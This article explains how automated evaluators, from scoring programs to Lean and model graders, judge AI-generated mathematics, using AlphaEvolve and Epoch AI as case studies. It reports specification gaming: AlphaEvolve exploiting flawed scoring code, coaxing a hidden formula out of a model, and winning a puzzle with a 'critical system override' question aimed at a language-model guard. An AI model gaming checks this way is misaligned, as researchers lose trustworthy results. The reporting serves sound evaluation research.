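# How automated evaluators and AI reviewers judge AI-generated mathematics

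## What an automated evaluator of mathematics has to decide

Automated evaluation of mathematics is the use of software to decide which mathematical results to keep, report or publish. Mathematicians have long used software to check calculations, but they now also need it to sift results, because AI systems write mathematics faster than people can read it. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. A system that works at this pace has an *acceptance rule*, a condition that a result must meet before the system accepts it, and the value of the accepted results depends on what the rule tests. The condition may be a high score from a program, a good mark from a language model (software that learns from large amounts of text and produces text), a proof that a computer can check step by step, or the approval of an AI reviewer.

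### The questions a referee answers together

Journals take the same decision with the help of referees, mathematicians who know the field and advise the editors. Littlewood (1928), in *Referee's report by John Edensor Littlewood*, recommended that the Royal Society print a paper on the law of large numbers in full, and called its results "new and important". He could hardly have done so without also believing that the theorems were true and that they settled what their author had set out to settle. That makes four questions behind one recommendation:

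- Does the result address the intended problem?
- Is it correct?
- Is it new?
- Is it worth having?

A human author usually chose the problem and knows what it means, so there is rarely doubt that the result addresses the intended one. An AI system receives the problem as text, and if the wording is loose, the system may prove an easier statement that fits the words. For example, if the problem is to prove that a bound holds for every large number *n*, a proof that it holds for infinitely many *n* may be correct and still leave the problem open.

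Journals require less checking for correctness than an outsider might expect. Steven Krantz's *A Primer of Mathematical Writing, Second Edition* (2016) allows a referee to leave some details unchecked if the referee is confident of the paper's correctness and importance. Andrew Granville's *Accepted proofs* (2023) describes the general understanding that authors are responsible for the correctness of their papers, while referees should make a serious effort to verify the details. The *Electronic Journal of Probability* tells its referees not to check technical results line by line unless they feel that the paper depends on it. Expert approval is therefore good evidence of correctness but not a guarantee, which matters when researchers measure a machine's verdicts against those of experts.

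Novelty depends on what other people have already published, so an evaluator can't judge it from the result alone. For example, the mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains the Erdős Problems database, a public list of problems posed by Paul Erdős that labels each one open or solved. "Open" means only that the maintainers don't know of a solution; one may already exist in an old journal under a different name. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) counted the entries on a companion wiki that tracks AI work on these problems, with data up to 30 June 2026. The wiki listed 57 problems on which an AI system had worked with little human involvement and nobody had identified comparable earlier work, and 24 where someone later did. The wiki includes partial and mistaken results, so these are not counts of solved problems, and a problem can move from the larger group to the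 smaller one if someone finds comparable earlier work.

Even a correct and new result may not matter much. The reviewer guidance in *ReviewMap* (2026) says that a first solution to a problem can have limited significance, while a large validation of a known technique can be quite significant. The Annals of Statistics' *guidelines for referees* say that judging a paper's interest is partly subjective and that technical sophistication alone is not enough for publication.

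First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet made public, shows that a solution can do well on one of these judgements and poorly on another. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) instructed about 30 referees to give correctness the most weight and also to assess novelty, exposition and attribution. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by carrying over a proof that the problem's author had already published for a related question. Several of the solutions submitted for that problem copied the earlier paper's phrasing, and even its labels, without citing it. The organisers remark that this would have counted as plagiarism in a human author's paper, and no test of correctness detects it. For the third batch, in October 2026, the organisers scored correctness, exposition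 and attribution separately. The best system, ProofCouncil, met the threshold for correctness on nine problems out of ten and, as Jiang and colleagues report, received full marks for exposition on four.

### Four kinds of evaluator

A *scoring program* is ordinary code that tests a *construction*, meaning an explicit mathematical object such as a graph, a packing of spheres or a matrix. The program checks that the object obeys the rules of the problem and computes a score, such as the number of spheres that fit. Apart from bugs and rounding errors, its result for that object is final. But the result applies to the intended problem only if the programmer encoded that problem correctly. The programmer can also store the best known value, and a construction that beats it is new in at least that sense.

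*Lean* is a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Its users rarely write out every inference. They call tactics, small programs that fill in steps such as an induction or a substitution, and they use mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Lean's kernel, a core program, then checks the finished proof against the rules of the logic. A language model can therefore guess at steps, because the kernel rejects any that do not follow. A careful user still checks which axioms the proof relies on, because Lean lets an author cover a gap with a placeholder axiom. Jiang and colleagues cite audits in which a filter that only compiled the proof and scanned its source text let such placeholders through.

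The kernel cannot test *statement fidelity*, which is whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. An audit of five collections of Lean problems mechanically confirmed 398 defects. Some theorems had counterexamples. Others were vacuous because their assumptions contradicted one another, so any conclusion followed. Lean accepts a correct proof of a vacuous theorem, but the proof does not show that the intended result is true.

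A *model grader* is a language model that reads a proof in ordinary prose and returns a mark or a verdict. It can grade proofs that haven't been translated into Lean, which is still most proofs, but its judgment is not guaranteed to be correct. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 leading models on solutions to competition problems and found that they still fell short of agreement with expert markers.

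A *reviewer agent* is a language model with tools. It reviews a whole report or paper, may run code or search the literature, and can demand revisions. Of the four, only it can search for earlier publications, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that a result is new. Jiang and colleagues point out that search tools for theorems have incomplete coverage and may miss a theorem that is worded differently. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems, mostly in computing, and found that only 38% reported any method for verifying novelty. They treat the figure as indicative because their coders agreed less well on novelty than on simpler matters, such as whether a system's developers had released its code.

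| Evaluator | Intended problem? | Correct? | New? | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring program | Only as far as the code captures the problem | Yes, for the construction and its score | Only against a stored record | No |
| Lean | No | Yes, for the formal statement | No | No |
| Model grader | An opinion | An opinion | Only from what the model has learned | An opinion |
| Reviewer agent | An opinion | An opinion, sometimes with a computation behind it | A literature search, which may miss things | An opinion |

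Ding and colleagues rank sources of verification by strength, with formal verifiers at the top, executable tests below them, and human judgement and a model's opinion near the bottom. The stronger sources tend to cover fewer questions. Lean gives the most reliable answer, but to only one of the four questions, while the reviewer agent gives less reliable answers to all of them. Li (2026) writes in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that passing a program's tests or a proof checker shows only that a result satisfies the stated constraints.

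### Finding an answer and checking it

Scoring programs work as well as they do because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. One such problem is to join every pair of 42 points with a line and colour each line red or blue so that no five points have all ten of their connecting lines the same colour. There are 861 lines and so 2<sup>861</sup> colourings, roughly a 1 followed by 259 zeros, which is too many for any computer to try. But a short program can check a given colouring in moments by inspecting all 850,668 sets of five points, regardless of who found the colouring or how.

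Now take the opposite claim for 43 points, that every colouring contains such a set of five. One colouring without such a set would refute this, but confirming it requires an argument that covers all 2<sup>903</sup> colourings. Jiang and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in solvers for logical constraints. A user can often check a solution directly against the constraints, but an independent check that no solution exists may require a log of the solver's reasoning and a reconstruction of the proof.

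Most theorems resemble the claim about 43 points, and a general proof in prose has no short test. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) explains that one false assertion in the middle can make the whole argument unsound, even when every later step is locally valid and the error is hard to see. A grader therefore cannot judge a proof from a few sampled lines. The flaws are not randomly distributed, either. The referees of Abouzaid and colleagues repeatedly found that AI solutions treated the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. Detail in the routine parts makes a proof look careful, so a grader that responds to general appearance will tend to be too lenient.

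Lean lets a program check a general proof, but the proof must first be written in full formal detail. That can take a lot of work even when the mathematics is familiar. Jiang and colleagues report that a group of Claude agents at Anthropic, with occasional human direction, took eleven days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved long before.

### False acceptance, false rejection and precision

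A *false acceptance* occurs when an evaluator accepts a result that is wrong or does not answer the question asked. A *false rejection* occurs when it turns away a correct result that does answer the question. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) supplies real cases of both. Simple set-ups, including a direct request to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, repeatedly accepted proofs that were invalid and objected pedantically to valid ones. A more elaborate grader, which worked through each proof step by step, found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs and verified eight of the 11 valid ones. (Readers of that paper should note that it counts a detected flaw as a "positive", so that its "false negatives" are false acceptances.)

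Somebody who has to decide whether to spend a week on an accepted result needs another number, the *precision*: the share of accepted results that are in fact correct. Let *p* be the share of all attempts that are correct, *a* the rate at which the evaluator accepts correct attempts, and *b* the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

The numerator is the share of all attempts that are correct and accepted, and the denominator is the share that the evaluator accepts, correct or not.

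To illustrate the formula, suppose an AI system makes 1,000 attempts at various problems and 50 are correct, so *p* = 0.05. If the evaluator accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, it accepts 45 correct results and 95 wrong ones, 140 in total. Its precision is 45/140, or 32%, so about two-thirds of the results that reach a mathematician are wrong.

An evaluator's precision depends on the proportion of attempts that are correct as well as on the evaluator itself. The same evaluator would have a precision of 90% if half of the attempts were correct, but 8% if one in a hundred were. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions that a difference in measured precision can reflect both the verifier and the proportion of correct answers. An evaluator may therefore have high precision on exercises, which the AI system usually solves, but low precision on open problems, which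 the system usually fails to solve.

When correct attempts are rare, false acceptances lower an evaluator's precision much more than false rejections do. In the example, accepting every correct result would raise precision only from 32% to 34%, while accepting 1% of wrong results instead of 10% would raise it to 83%. For the same reason, *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) argues that a verifier with many candidates to choose from can miss some correct ones, as long as its acceptances are reliable. The argument is weaker for a hard open problem, where there may be only one correct attempt and nothing would prompt anyone to recheck it if the evaluator rejected it.

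Small tests give little information about precision when few attempts are correct. The step-by-step grader rejected all ten invalid proofs, which is a good result, but a grader that wrongly accepts 26% of invalid proofs would still reject all ten about one time in twenty. If such a grader accepted eight of every 11 valid proofs and 5% of attempts were correct, its precision would be about 13%. The step-by-step grader's true precision could be that low, or it could be close to 100%.

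### When evaluators make the same mistakes

An obvious remedy is to check twice. Suppose a second evaluator with the same rates examines the 140 accepted results in the invented example, and its errors are independent of the first evaluator's. It keeps 90% of the 45 correct results and 10% of the 95 wrong ones, which raises the precision to 81%. The odds that an attempt is correct start at 1 to 19, and each independent check it passes multiplies them by *a*/*b*, which is 9. The odds are therefore 9 to 19 after the first check and 81 to 19 after the second.

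The gain from a second reviewer depends on how independent its mistakes are from the first reviewer's. A second reviewer that makes exactly the same mistakes accepts the same 140 results, including the 95 wrong ones. Real cases lie between full independence and identical mistakes. If the second reviewer accepted half of the wrong results that the first had accepted, the precision would be 46%.

| Checks in the invented example | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Precision |
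|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two, with independent errors | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Two, where the second accepts half of the first one's false acceptances | 40.5 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Two, with identical errors | 45 | 95 | 32% |

Statisticians call errors *correlated* when they tend to occur on the same items, and the errors of language models are strongly correlated. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fooled at least six of eight model judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, examined three leading models from different companies, each 91–93% accurate, and found that they erred together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The same authors express the loss as an effective number of judges,

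$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where *n* is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between their errors. Ten weaker judges with an average correlation of 0.21 came to about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) arrived at about 2.2 for a panel of nine from seven model families. These two studies concern preferences between responses and inferences from short texts, so the numbers do not carry over to proofs. The direction probably does, since a plausible gap in a proof is just the kind of item on which similar readers slip together.

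A second opinion from another company's model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models. But Hossain and colleagues tested newer models and measured nearly the same correlation across companies as within one. Adding votes can also hurt. Iyengar proves that a majority vote lowers the precision attainable with many attempts when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. The model judges met this condition on MATH-500, though not on a set of science questions. A Lean proof or a numerical test is likely to add more than another model's reading of the same prose, because it fails in different ways.

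### An evaluator as the target of a search

The discussion so far has assumed that the evaluator judges a fixed batch of attempts once, at the end. Many systems instead use it inside a loop, where they generate attempts until one passes, keep the attempt with the best score, or revise a proof until the reviewer stops objecting. Each practice changes the mix of results that the evaluator judges.

Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false acceptance. In the invented example, each attempt at a problem the system cannot solve still has a 10% chance of being accepted. If these chances are independent, the probability that the evaluator accepts at least one wrong answer in 20 attempts is 88%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the general pattern that the more attempts a system needs before one passes, the more likely that pass is to be a false acceptance, so passes are least reliable on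 the problems that need the longest search.

On problems that the system can sometimes solve, repetition helps up to a limit. If a system picks at random among its accepted attempts, Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a correct one after *N* attempts is

$$S_N = \text{precision} \times \bigl(1 - (1-s)^N\bigr),$$

where *s* is the share of attempts that the evaluator accepts, 14% in the example. With a 5% chance of success on each attempt, the system submits a correct result 4.5% of the time after one attempt and 25% after ten. It then levels off at 32%, the precision, however long it runs. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) states the same limit for systems that sample until the verifier accepts. On MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes, Iyengar compared two figures for one small model: at least one of its many answers was correct on 98% of the problems, while a majority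 vote among them picked the correct answer on about 43%.

A system that keeps the highest-scoring result depends on how reliable the evaluator is at the top of its range. Iyengar treats this as an empirical matter, since the top scores may be more or less trustworthy than the average acceptance. A scoring program may have a bug that gives an invalid object a record score. Checking one ordinary object would probably not trigger the bug, but a search for higher scores tends to select objects that do.

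Revising a proof in response to a reviewer agent makes the final draft harder to judge than the first. The agent's objections show the writer which errors it can detect. The writer repairs those, so any remaining errors are ones the reviewer missed. Revision can also make a proof worse. In the third batch of First Proof, according to Jiang and colleagues, ProofCouncil's own revision loop replaced a better argument with a weaker one before the referees saw the proof.

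## AlphaEvolve: constructions accepted by a scoring program

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for mathematical constructions by rewriting computer programs. A language model writes the programs, the programs produce constructions, and the user's scoring program rates each construction. The score alone determines whether a construction is accepted, though the user can have a referee, model grader or proof assistant check it afterwards. Benchmarks use scoring programs to mark a finished answer once, whereas AlphaEvolve calls its scoring program thousands of times and builds on whatever scores well.

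### One round of the search

Suppose the task is to place *N* equal circles in a unit square and make them as large as possible. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, uses this problem to introduce the method. The evolving program proposes only the centres $c_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and the scoring program works out the largest radius that fits:

$$r = \min\Bigl(\min_i\{x_i,\,1-x_i,\,y_i,\,1-y_i\},\ \tfrac12\min_{i<j}\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert\Bigr).$$

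The first part keeps the circles inside the square and the second stops them from overlapping. One round then goes as follows.

1. The language model receives some of the better programs so far, along with the user's description of the problem and any advice, and writes a changed version.
2. The system runs the new program for a fixed time, say 100 seconds. The program looks for the best construction it can find, usually starting from the best one that earlier programs found.
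3. The scoring program checks that construction and returns a number.
4. The higher-scoring programs go into the pool from which the model works in the next round.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of using AlphaEvolve. In *search mode*, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for constructions. Calling a language model is slow and expensive, but the program it writes can try millions of constructions cheaply. In *generalizer mode*, the program must produce a construction for any size *n* and is scored on its average result over many sizes. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. For one of the easier problems, a cheap language model beat the best published bound at a total cost of a few dollars.

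The search needs partial credit, since a score that is zero for almost every attempt doesn't distinguish near misses from poor attempts. To find cylinders that all touch one another, for example, the team could have counted the touching pairs, but they got better results from a score that measured how far each pair was from touching. Partial credit also gives invalid objects a score, so the programmer has to keep them from getting the best one. One problem asks for a large set *A* of whole numbers up to *N* in which no pair has a certain forbidden property. The team scored each set by |*A*|/*N* minus the number of forbidden pairs. Since |*A*|/*N* is at most 1, one forbidden pair brings the score down to zero or below, and only valid sets can have positive scores.

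### Results on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some of them already solved, and reported both failures and successes. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known construction in most cases, found a better one in several, and did not match it in others.

| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve | Better is |
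|---|---|---|---|
| Unit spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | higher |
| Points in a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 | higher |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes | 2.9121 | 2.8945 | lower |
| Exponent comparing sums and differences of sets of integers | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | higher |
| Upper bound on a constant in an autocorrelation inequality | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | lower |
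| Lower bound on the constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality | 1.5675 (exact) | about 1.533 | higher |
| Length of a sequence of +1s and −1s with discrepancy 2 | 1,160 | 380 | higher |

These results depended on how much help AlphaEvolve had. On the last problem, it reached length 200 without advice before progress slowed, and 380 in the same amount of time after the team suggested a type of sequence to try. On another problem, about sets of integers whose differences cover a long interval, it beat the record only after the team showed it code for a classical construction.

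The best known result for a problem can also change. After Google's first announcement, other mathematicians raised the sums-and-differences exponent to 1.173077, using methods closer to the original ones. In a problem about splitting *N*! into large factors, the team listed 20 values of *N* at which AlphaEvolve beat an existing program. A later method computed the exact optimum, and AlphaEvolve had reached it at ten of the 20. A construction that beats the stored record may therefore still be some way from the best possible.

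### High scores without solutions

The team also encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search raised its score through a flaw in the set-up. This happened on their first problem, which was to find a function *f* whose overlap with shifted copies of itself stays large, relative to its total size, for every shift between 0 and 1. The scoring program estimated the integrals numerically, from finitely many values, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always arrived at a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method to get an impossibly high score. The team did not rerun the problem, but they say they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed size. That restriction worked on several related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds.

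A second exploit came from the gaps between data points. The problem is to find how few triangles a large graph can have if it contains a given share of all possible edges. The team asked for 100 weighted graphs and plotted each one's triangle density against its edge density. They joined neighbouring points with straight lines and told AlphaEvolve to minimise the area underneath. But the true minimum curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it, through combinations of densities that no graph achieves. AlphaEvolve placed the points to cut off as much of these bulges as possible, and the resulting area was smaller than the area under the true curve.

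They repaired the score using two facts about the true curve: it never falls as the edge density rises, and its slope is never more than 3. From each point they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve lies on or below all of these lines, so the area under them can't be smaller than the true area. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the right answer.

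In both cases there was outside evidence that something was wrong, because mathematicians had already proved an upper limit for the first problem and solved the second completely. On an open problem, nobody may know which scores are impossible, so a small gain from exploiting the scoring program would look like a real improvement.

Language models made the scoring program less reliable. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden function. They could request its values at chosen points or question a cheap language model that had been given the function and instructed not to reveal it. Each query counted against them. The search found questions that led the model to quote the formula. The team then allowed only "yes" or "no" and treated any other answer as "yes". This closed the loophole, but the cheap model still often gave wrong answers.

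A logic puzzle produced the clearest failure. Three language models played guards: one who always lies, one who always tells the truth, and one who is truthful only about a particular door. The program had two yes-or-no questions to locate a $110 prize, and its score was the average winnings over all 36 arrangements. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that guarantee the $110 in principle, but the guards misunderstood the convoluted wording and the strategy earned only $83. Rewording raised that to $94. The search then produced a manipulative question, which announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth, and this earned the full $110. Selecting the highest score would therefore keep the manipulative question and discard the correct solution. The team did not fix this problem. An obvious remedy would be to require questions in a formal notation, which ordinary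 code could answer without misunderstanding.

### A constraint tested at eleven points

Georgiev and colleagues also warn about "leaky" scoring programs that test a condition such as positivity at only some of the points where it must hold. A small invented example shows how large the leak can be. The task is to minimise

$$\int_0^1 f(x)\,dx \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)\ge 0 \text{ for all } x \text{ in } [0,1].$$

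The answer is 0. But suppose the scoring program tests *f* only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and consider

$$f(x) = -M\sin^2(10\pi x).$$

At each of the eleven test points, 10π*x* is a whole multiple of π, so the sine is zero and *f* passes. Everywhere else *f* is negative. Sin² averages ½ over these complete cycles, so the integral is −*M*/2. Increasing *M* lowers the integral and improves the score without limit. Testing 1,001 points instead of eleven would not help, because a faster oscillation would pass in the same way.

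What helps is a limit on how fast *f* can change. A function has Lipschitz constant *L* if |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L*|*x* − *y*| for every *x* and *y*. Each *x* in [0,1] lies within 0.05 of some test point *g*, so a function that passes the test satisfies

$$f(x) \ \ge\ f(g) - L\,|x-g| \ \ge\ -0.05L.$$

The guarantee is still weaker than *f* ≥ 0. For example, a zigzag that is zero at the test points and falls with slope *L* on either side of them passes, even though it dips to −0.05*L* halfway between them and has an integral of −0.025*L*.

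If the scoring program adds a margin and requires *f*(*g*) ≥ 0.05*L* at every test point, the same inequality gives *f*(*x*) ≥ 0 everywhere. But the program then also rejects some valid functions. If it uses one fixed *L* for all candidates, it rejects the correct answer, *f* = 0, and the lowest integral it can accept is 0.025*L*. Together, the lenient and strict tests place the true minimum between −0.025*L* and 0.025*L*. A finer grid does help here, and with 1,001 points the range shrinks to ±0.00025*L*.

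All of this requires a value of *L* that the search cannot influence. If the program estimates *L* from the differences between test values, its estimate for the sine function is zero, because all the test values are the same. The user has to prove a bound on *L*, as the team could for the slope of the triangle curve, or restrict the form of *f*. For instance, if *f* must be linear between neighbouring test points, then it is non-negative everywhere if it is non-negative at those points, so the original test is exact.

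### Exact arithmetic, intervals and rechecking

Rounding can also cause leaks. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 digits, so a number just below zero may be rounded to zero. Rational arithmetic avoids this by storing each number as a fraction of two whole numbers, but it is slower. For a problem about how tightly a function and its Fourier transform can both be confined, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast scoring program that rounded with a slower one that used rational arithmetic. For a related bound on sphere packing, they needed extended precision and rational arithmetic to define the scoring program at all. In a problem that counts how often points lie on lines, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made each test exact but excluded arrangements that need other numbers.

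Interval arithmetic accounts for rounding and for gaps between test points. It replaces each number with a range certain to contain it, and every operation produces a range certain to contain the result. In the sine example, as *x* runs from 0 to 0.1, the angle 10π*x* runs from 0 to π. The squared sine lies between 0 and 1, so *f* lies between −*M* and 0. The program cannot certify that *f* ≥ 0 and rejects the function. The bounds can be looser than necessary. For *x*² − *x* + 0.35 on [0,1], the method gives a lower bound of −0.65, although the true minimum is 0.1, because it treats the two *x* terms as if they varied separately. Cutting [0,1] into 20 equal pieces raises the bound to 0.05, which is enough to certify that the function is nonnegative.

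The team often blocked degenerate cases in advance. Nearly parallel cylinders touch far away, where numerical errors could create false contacts, so the team required all contacts to fall inside a cube of side 100. In a search for a polygon with many equal distances between its corners, they divided the error by the square of the shortest side so that the search could not lower the error by bunching corners together. They also worked on a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round the corners of a corridor. Standard geometry libraries accumulated errors that were hard to control, so the team moved the shape in very small steps and counted only the cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This proved a volume of at least 1.81, while their best estimate was 1.84.

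Some constructions are only approximate. A numerical search for touching spheres may end with overlaps below about 10<sup>−20</sup>, and the team used simple mathematical results to make such a near-solution exact. The team has not done this for its new spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere with a certain averaging property. The scoring program accepted any set with an error below 10<sup>−8</sup>, and the team calls the results candidates. It suggests using Arb, a library that tracks error bounds as interval arithmetic does, for a computer-assisted proof that an exact design lies close by.

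Exploits of a scoring program waste computing time but need not produce false results, because anyone can test a finished construction again with different code. The user can search with a fast program that can sometimes be exploited, then check the best result with a slower, stricter one. Nagda and colleagues did this when they used AlphaEvolve to prove that certain optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Their proofs needed small combinatorial structures called gadgets, and the time to check a gadget fully grew exponentially with its size. They had AlphaEvolve write a faster checker for the search, then rechecked the final gadgets with the slow original. The recheck matters because the faster checker was itself produced by a search for a high score.

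The reply is strong for packings and sets of integers. A second program catches bugs and rounding errors in the first, but if both encode the wrong problem, they will agree and the check will miss the error.

### When the answer is a rule for every case

Rechecking is less conclusive if the system has to find a rule that works in infinitely many cases. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) deals with singularities, points where the shape defined by polynomial equations crosses itself or comes to a sharp point. Geometers remove them by repeated *blow-ups*, which replace a singular point with the set of directions through it. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, which gives each stage a value that keeps falling but cannot fall forever. They have such functions in characteristic zero, which covers the ordinary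 real and complex numbers. In positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself some prime number of times gives 0, it is still unknown whether singularities can always be removed in dimension four and above.

Bérczi built a simplified simulator of the blow-up process and listed 26 numerical features of a singularity. AlphaEvolve had to combine the features into a ranking function, and the scoring program counted violations along simulated sequences of blow-ups. In the first few runs, the ranking functions relied on quantities that track time, such as the number of exceptional divisors (the pieces that blow-ups add) created so far. A function that falls whenever this count rises will fall at every step, whatever happens to the singularity, so its decrease doesn't show whether the process ends.

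Bérczi responded by giving each function only features of the current state, not the full history, and by running it twice on the same input to check that the outputs matched. The second run catches randomness and some kinds of hidden memory. It would not catch a step counter included in the features, so the choice of features matters at least as much.

Most of the effort went into redesigning the test cases, features and scoring rules over about eleven runs, lasting three hours to two days each. Early versions required the rank to fall at every step. This was too strict because even good candidates stall for a while in positive characteristic. The later rule required the best rank so far to improve at least once in every five steps. Bérczi also penalized functions that failed to fall when an obvious measure of progress fell, and required the leading value to reach zero exactly when the simulator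 reached its easy final phase.

One of the resulting functions had no violations on 71 test singularities, but its values could vary continuously. Such values can keep falling without reaching zero, as 1, ½, ¼ and so on do, so the perfect score did not rule out a process that never ends. A second function also scored perfectly and avoided this problem because its values were whole numbers. Bérczi then found a counterexample to a conjecture based on the second function, extended the test set to 100 cases that included the counterexamples, and evolved a third function with no violations. Anyone can recheck the third function's score on the 100 cases, but the general claim is still a conjecture about a toy version of the blow-up process.

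In the combinatorics study, Bérczi tried to make such overfitting harder. Renaming the vertices of a graph doesn't change the problem, so the scoring program renamed them at random several times and typically kept the worst result, or one close to it. Bérczi also preferred about ten short runs per problem to one long one, because each run exposed loopholes to close before the next.

### What a valid score leaves undecided

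Even when the scoring is faultless, a construction usually proves a bound in only one direction. The arrangement of 593 spheres proves that the maximum in 11 dimensions is at least 593, but the best proven upper bound is 868. A failed search doesn't prove a bound in either direction. AlphaEvolve could not get eight equal cylinders close to touching one another, which only suggests that seven is the maximum.

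Scores at particular sizes can also mislead about the general pattern. For a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Georgiev and colleagues asked for a tiling method that works on an *n* × *n* grid for every *n*, but scored it only when *n* was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found the optimum for those sizes but performed inconsistently on others. In another experiment, a construction in arithmetic modulo a prime near one billion seemed to beat a long-standing exponent. The team traced the improvement to the modest size of the example and concluded that the improvement would become negligible as the numbers grew.

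The team needed other evaluators to get from examples to a theorem. One problem is to find small *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction, in spaces built on arithmetic modulo a prime. AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction that did well for many primes. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived a formula for its size and a proof, and the team compared the formula with the computed sizes for several primes. AlphaProof, another Google system, then wrote a version of one of Deep Think's proofs that Lean could check. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The mathematicians therefore checked that proof by hand.

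An unbeaten score may also come with no explanation. For one autocorrelation problem, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 0.88922 to 0.961 with a step function of 50,000 parts, so irregular that the team had trouble plotting it. A weaker construction can be more useful to a mathematician. For *Nikodym sets*, which are closely related to Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve produced complicated surfaces that were not optimal. The team simplified them by hand into a better construction, which led to a separate paper by team member Terence Tao. In a problem about polynomials, the search fell short of the result the team expected. When they inspected its examples, they found an oversight in their own analysis and conjectured two new inequalities, which another mathematician has since proved.

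The scoring program also does not establish whether a construction is new, beyond comparing it with a stored record. On several classical inequalities, AlphaEvolve proposed the correct type of function within one or two attempts, which the team attributes to the language model recognising the problem. The origin of the four-dimensional Kakeya construction is less clear. It matched the construction in an earlier paper exactly outside a three-dimensional part of the space, up to trivial changes of variable, although nobody had explicitly given AlphaEvolve that paper. The model may have seen the paper in training or arrived at the same idea independently, and the score would be the same either way.

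## Epoch AI's open-problem benchmarks: checking an object or checking a Lean proof

AlphaEvolve runs its scoring program throughout a search, whereas Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, uses programs to mark finished answers to unsolved problems. These problems have no answer key, so Epoch has built benchmarks around two other acceptance rules. In *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a system submits a mathematical object, and a program written for that problem checks it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, published in September 2026, a system submits a Lean proof. The rule determines which problems a benchmark can include, which wrong answers it may accept and which right ones it may reject.

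### A verifier for each problem

Epoch calls the program that checks answers to each open problem a *verifier*. Some verifiers are easy to write. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668 × 668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A verifier can check the size and the entries, then compare all 222,778 pairs of rows. It uses only whole numbers, so there is no rounding error, and any grid that passes is a solution.

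For other problems, the benchmark has to specify what a submission must include besides the object itself. Epoch's list includes finding elliptic curves of large rank. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. Mathematicians have no proven method for computing the rank of every curve, but they can check that given solutions are independent. A verifier could therefore require the curve and a list of solutions. If it required only the curve, it would have to search for the solutions itself, and it might reject a correct curve because it ran out of time.

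Verification is harder still when the answer is a general method. Another problem asked for an algorithm to decide whether a knot has unknotting number 1, meaning that passing the string through itself once is enough to untie it. A program can test the algorithm on knots for which mathematicians already know the answer. But a wrong algorithm may get all of those right, and a correct one may be too slow to finish. Epoch removed this problem on 31 July 2026, along with one about finding a surface with many singularities, because the verifiers would not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. It had noted in June that the surface verifier could not yet handle one of the methods described for that problem.

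False acceptances are also possible. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) notes that Open Problems allows verifiers that provide strong numerical evidence rather than proof.

Even a perfect verifier can only confirm that an object works. If no such object exists, the system has nothing to submit, and a proof that none exists would not count. Adamczewski and Bloom report an estimate that 10–40% of the problems in Open Problems are unsolvable for this reason, which would limit a perfect system to a score between 60% and 90%. Epoch also later removed a problem that required a counterexample, because it was no longer confident that there was one small enough for the verifier to check.

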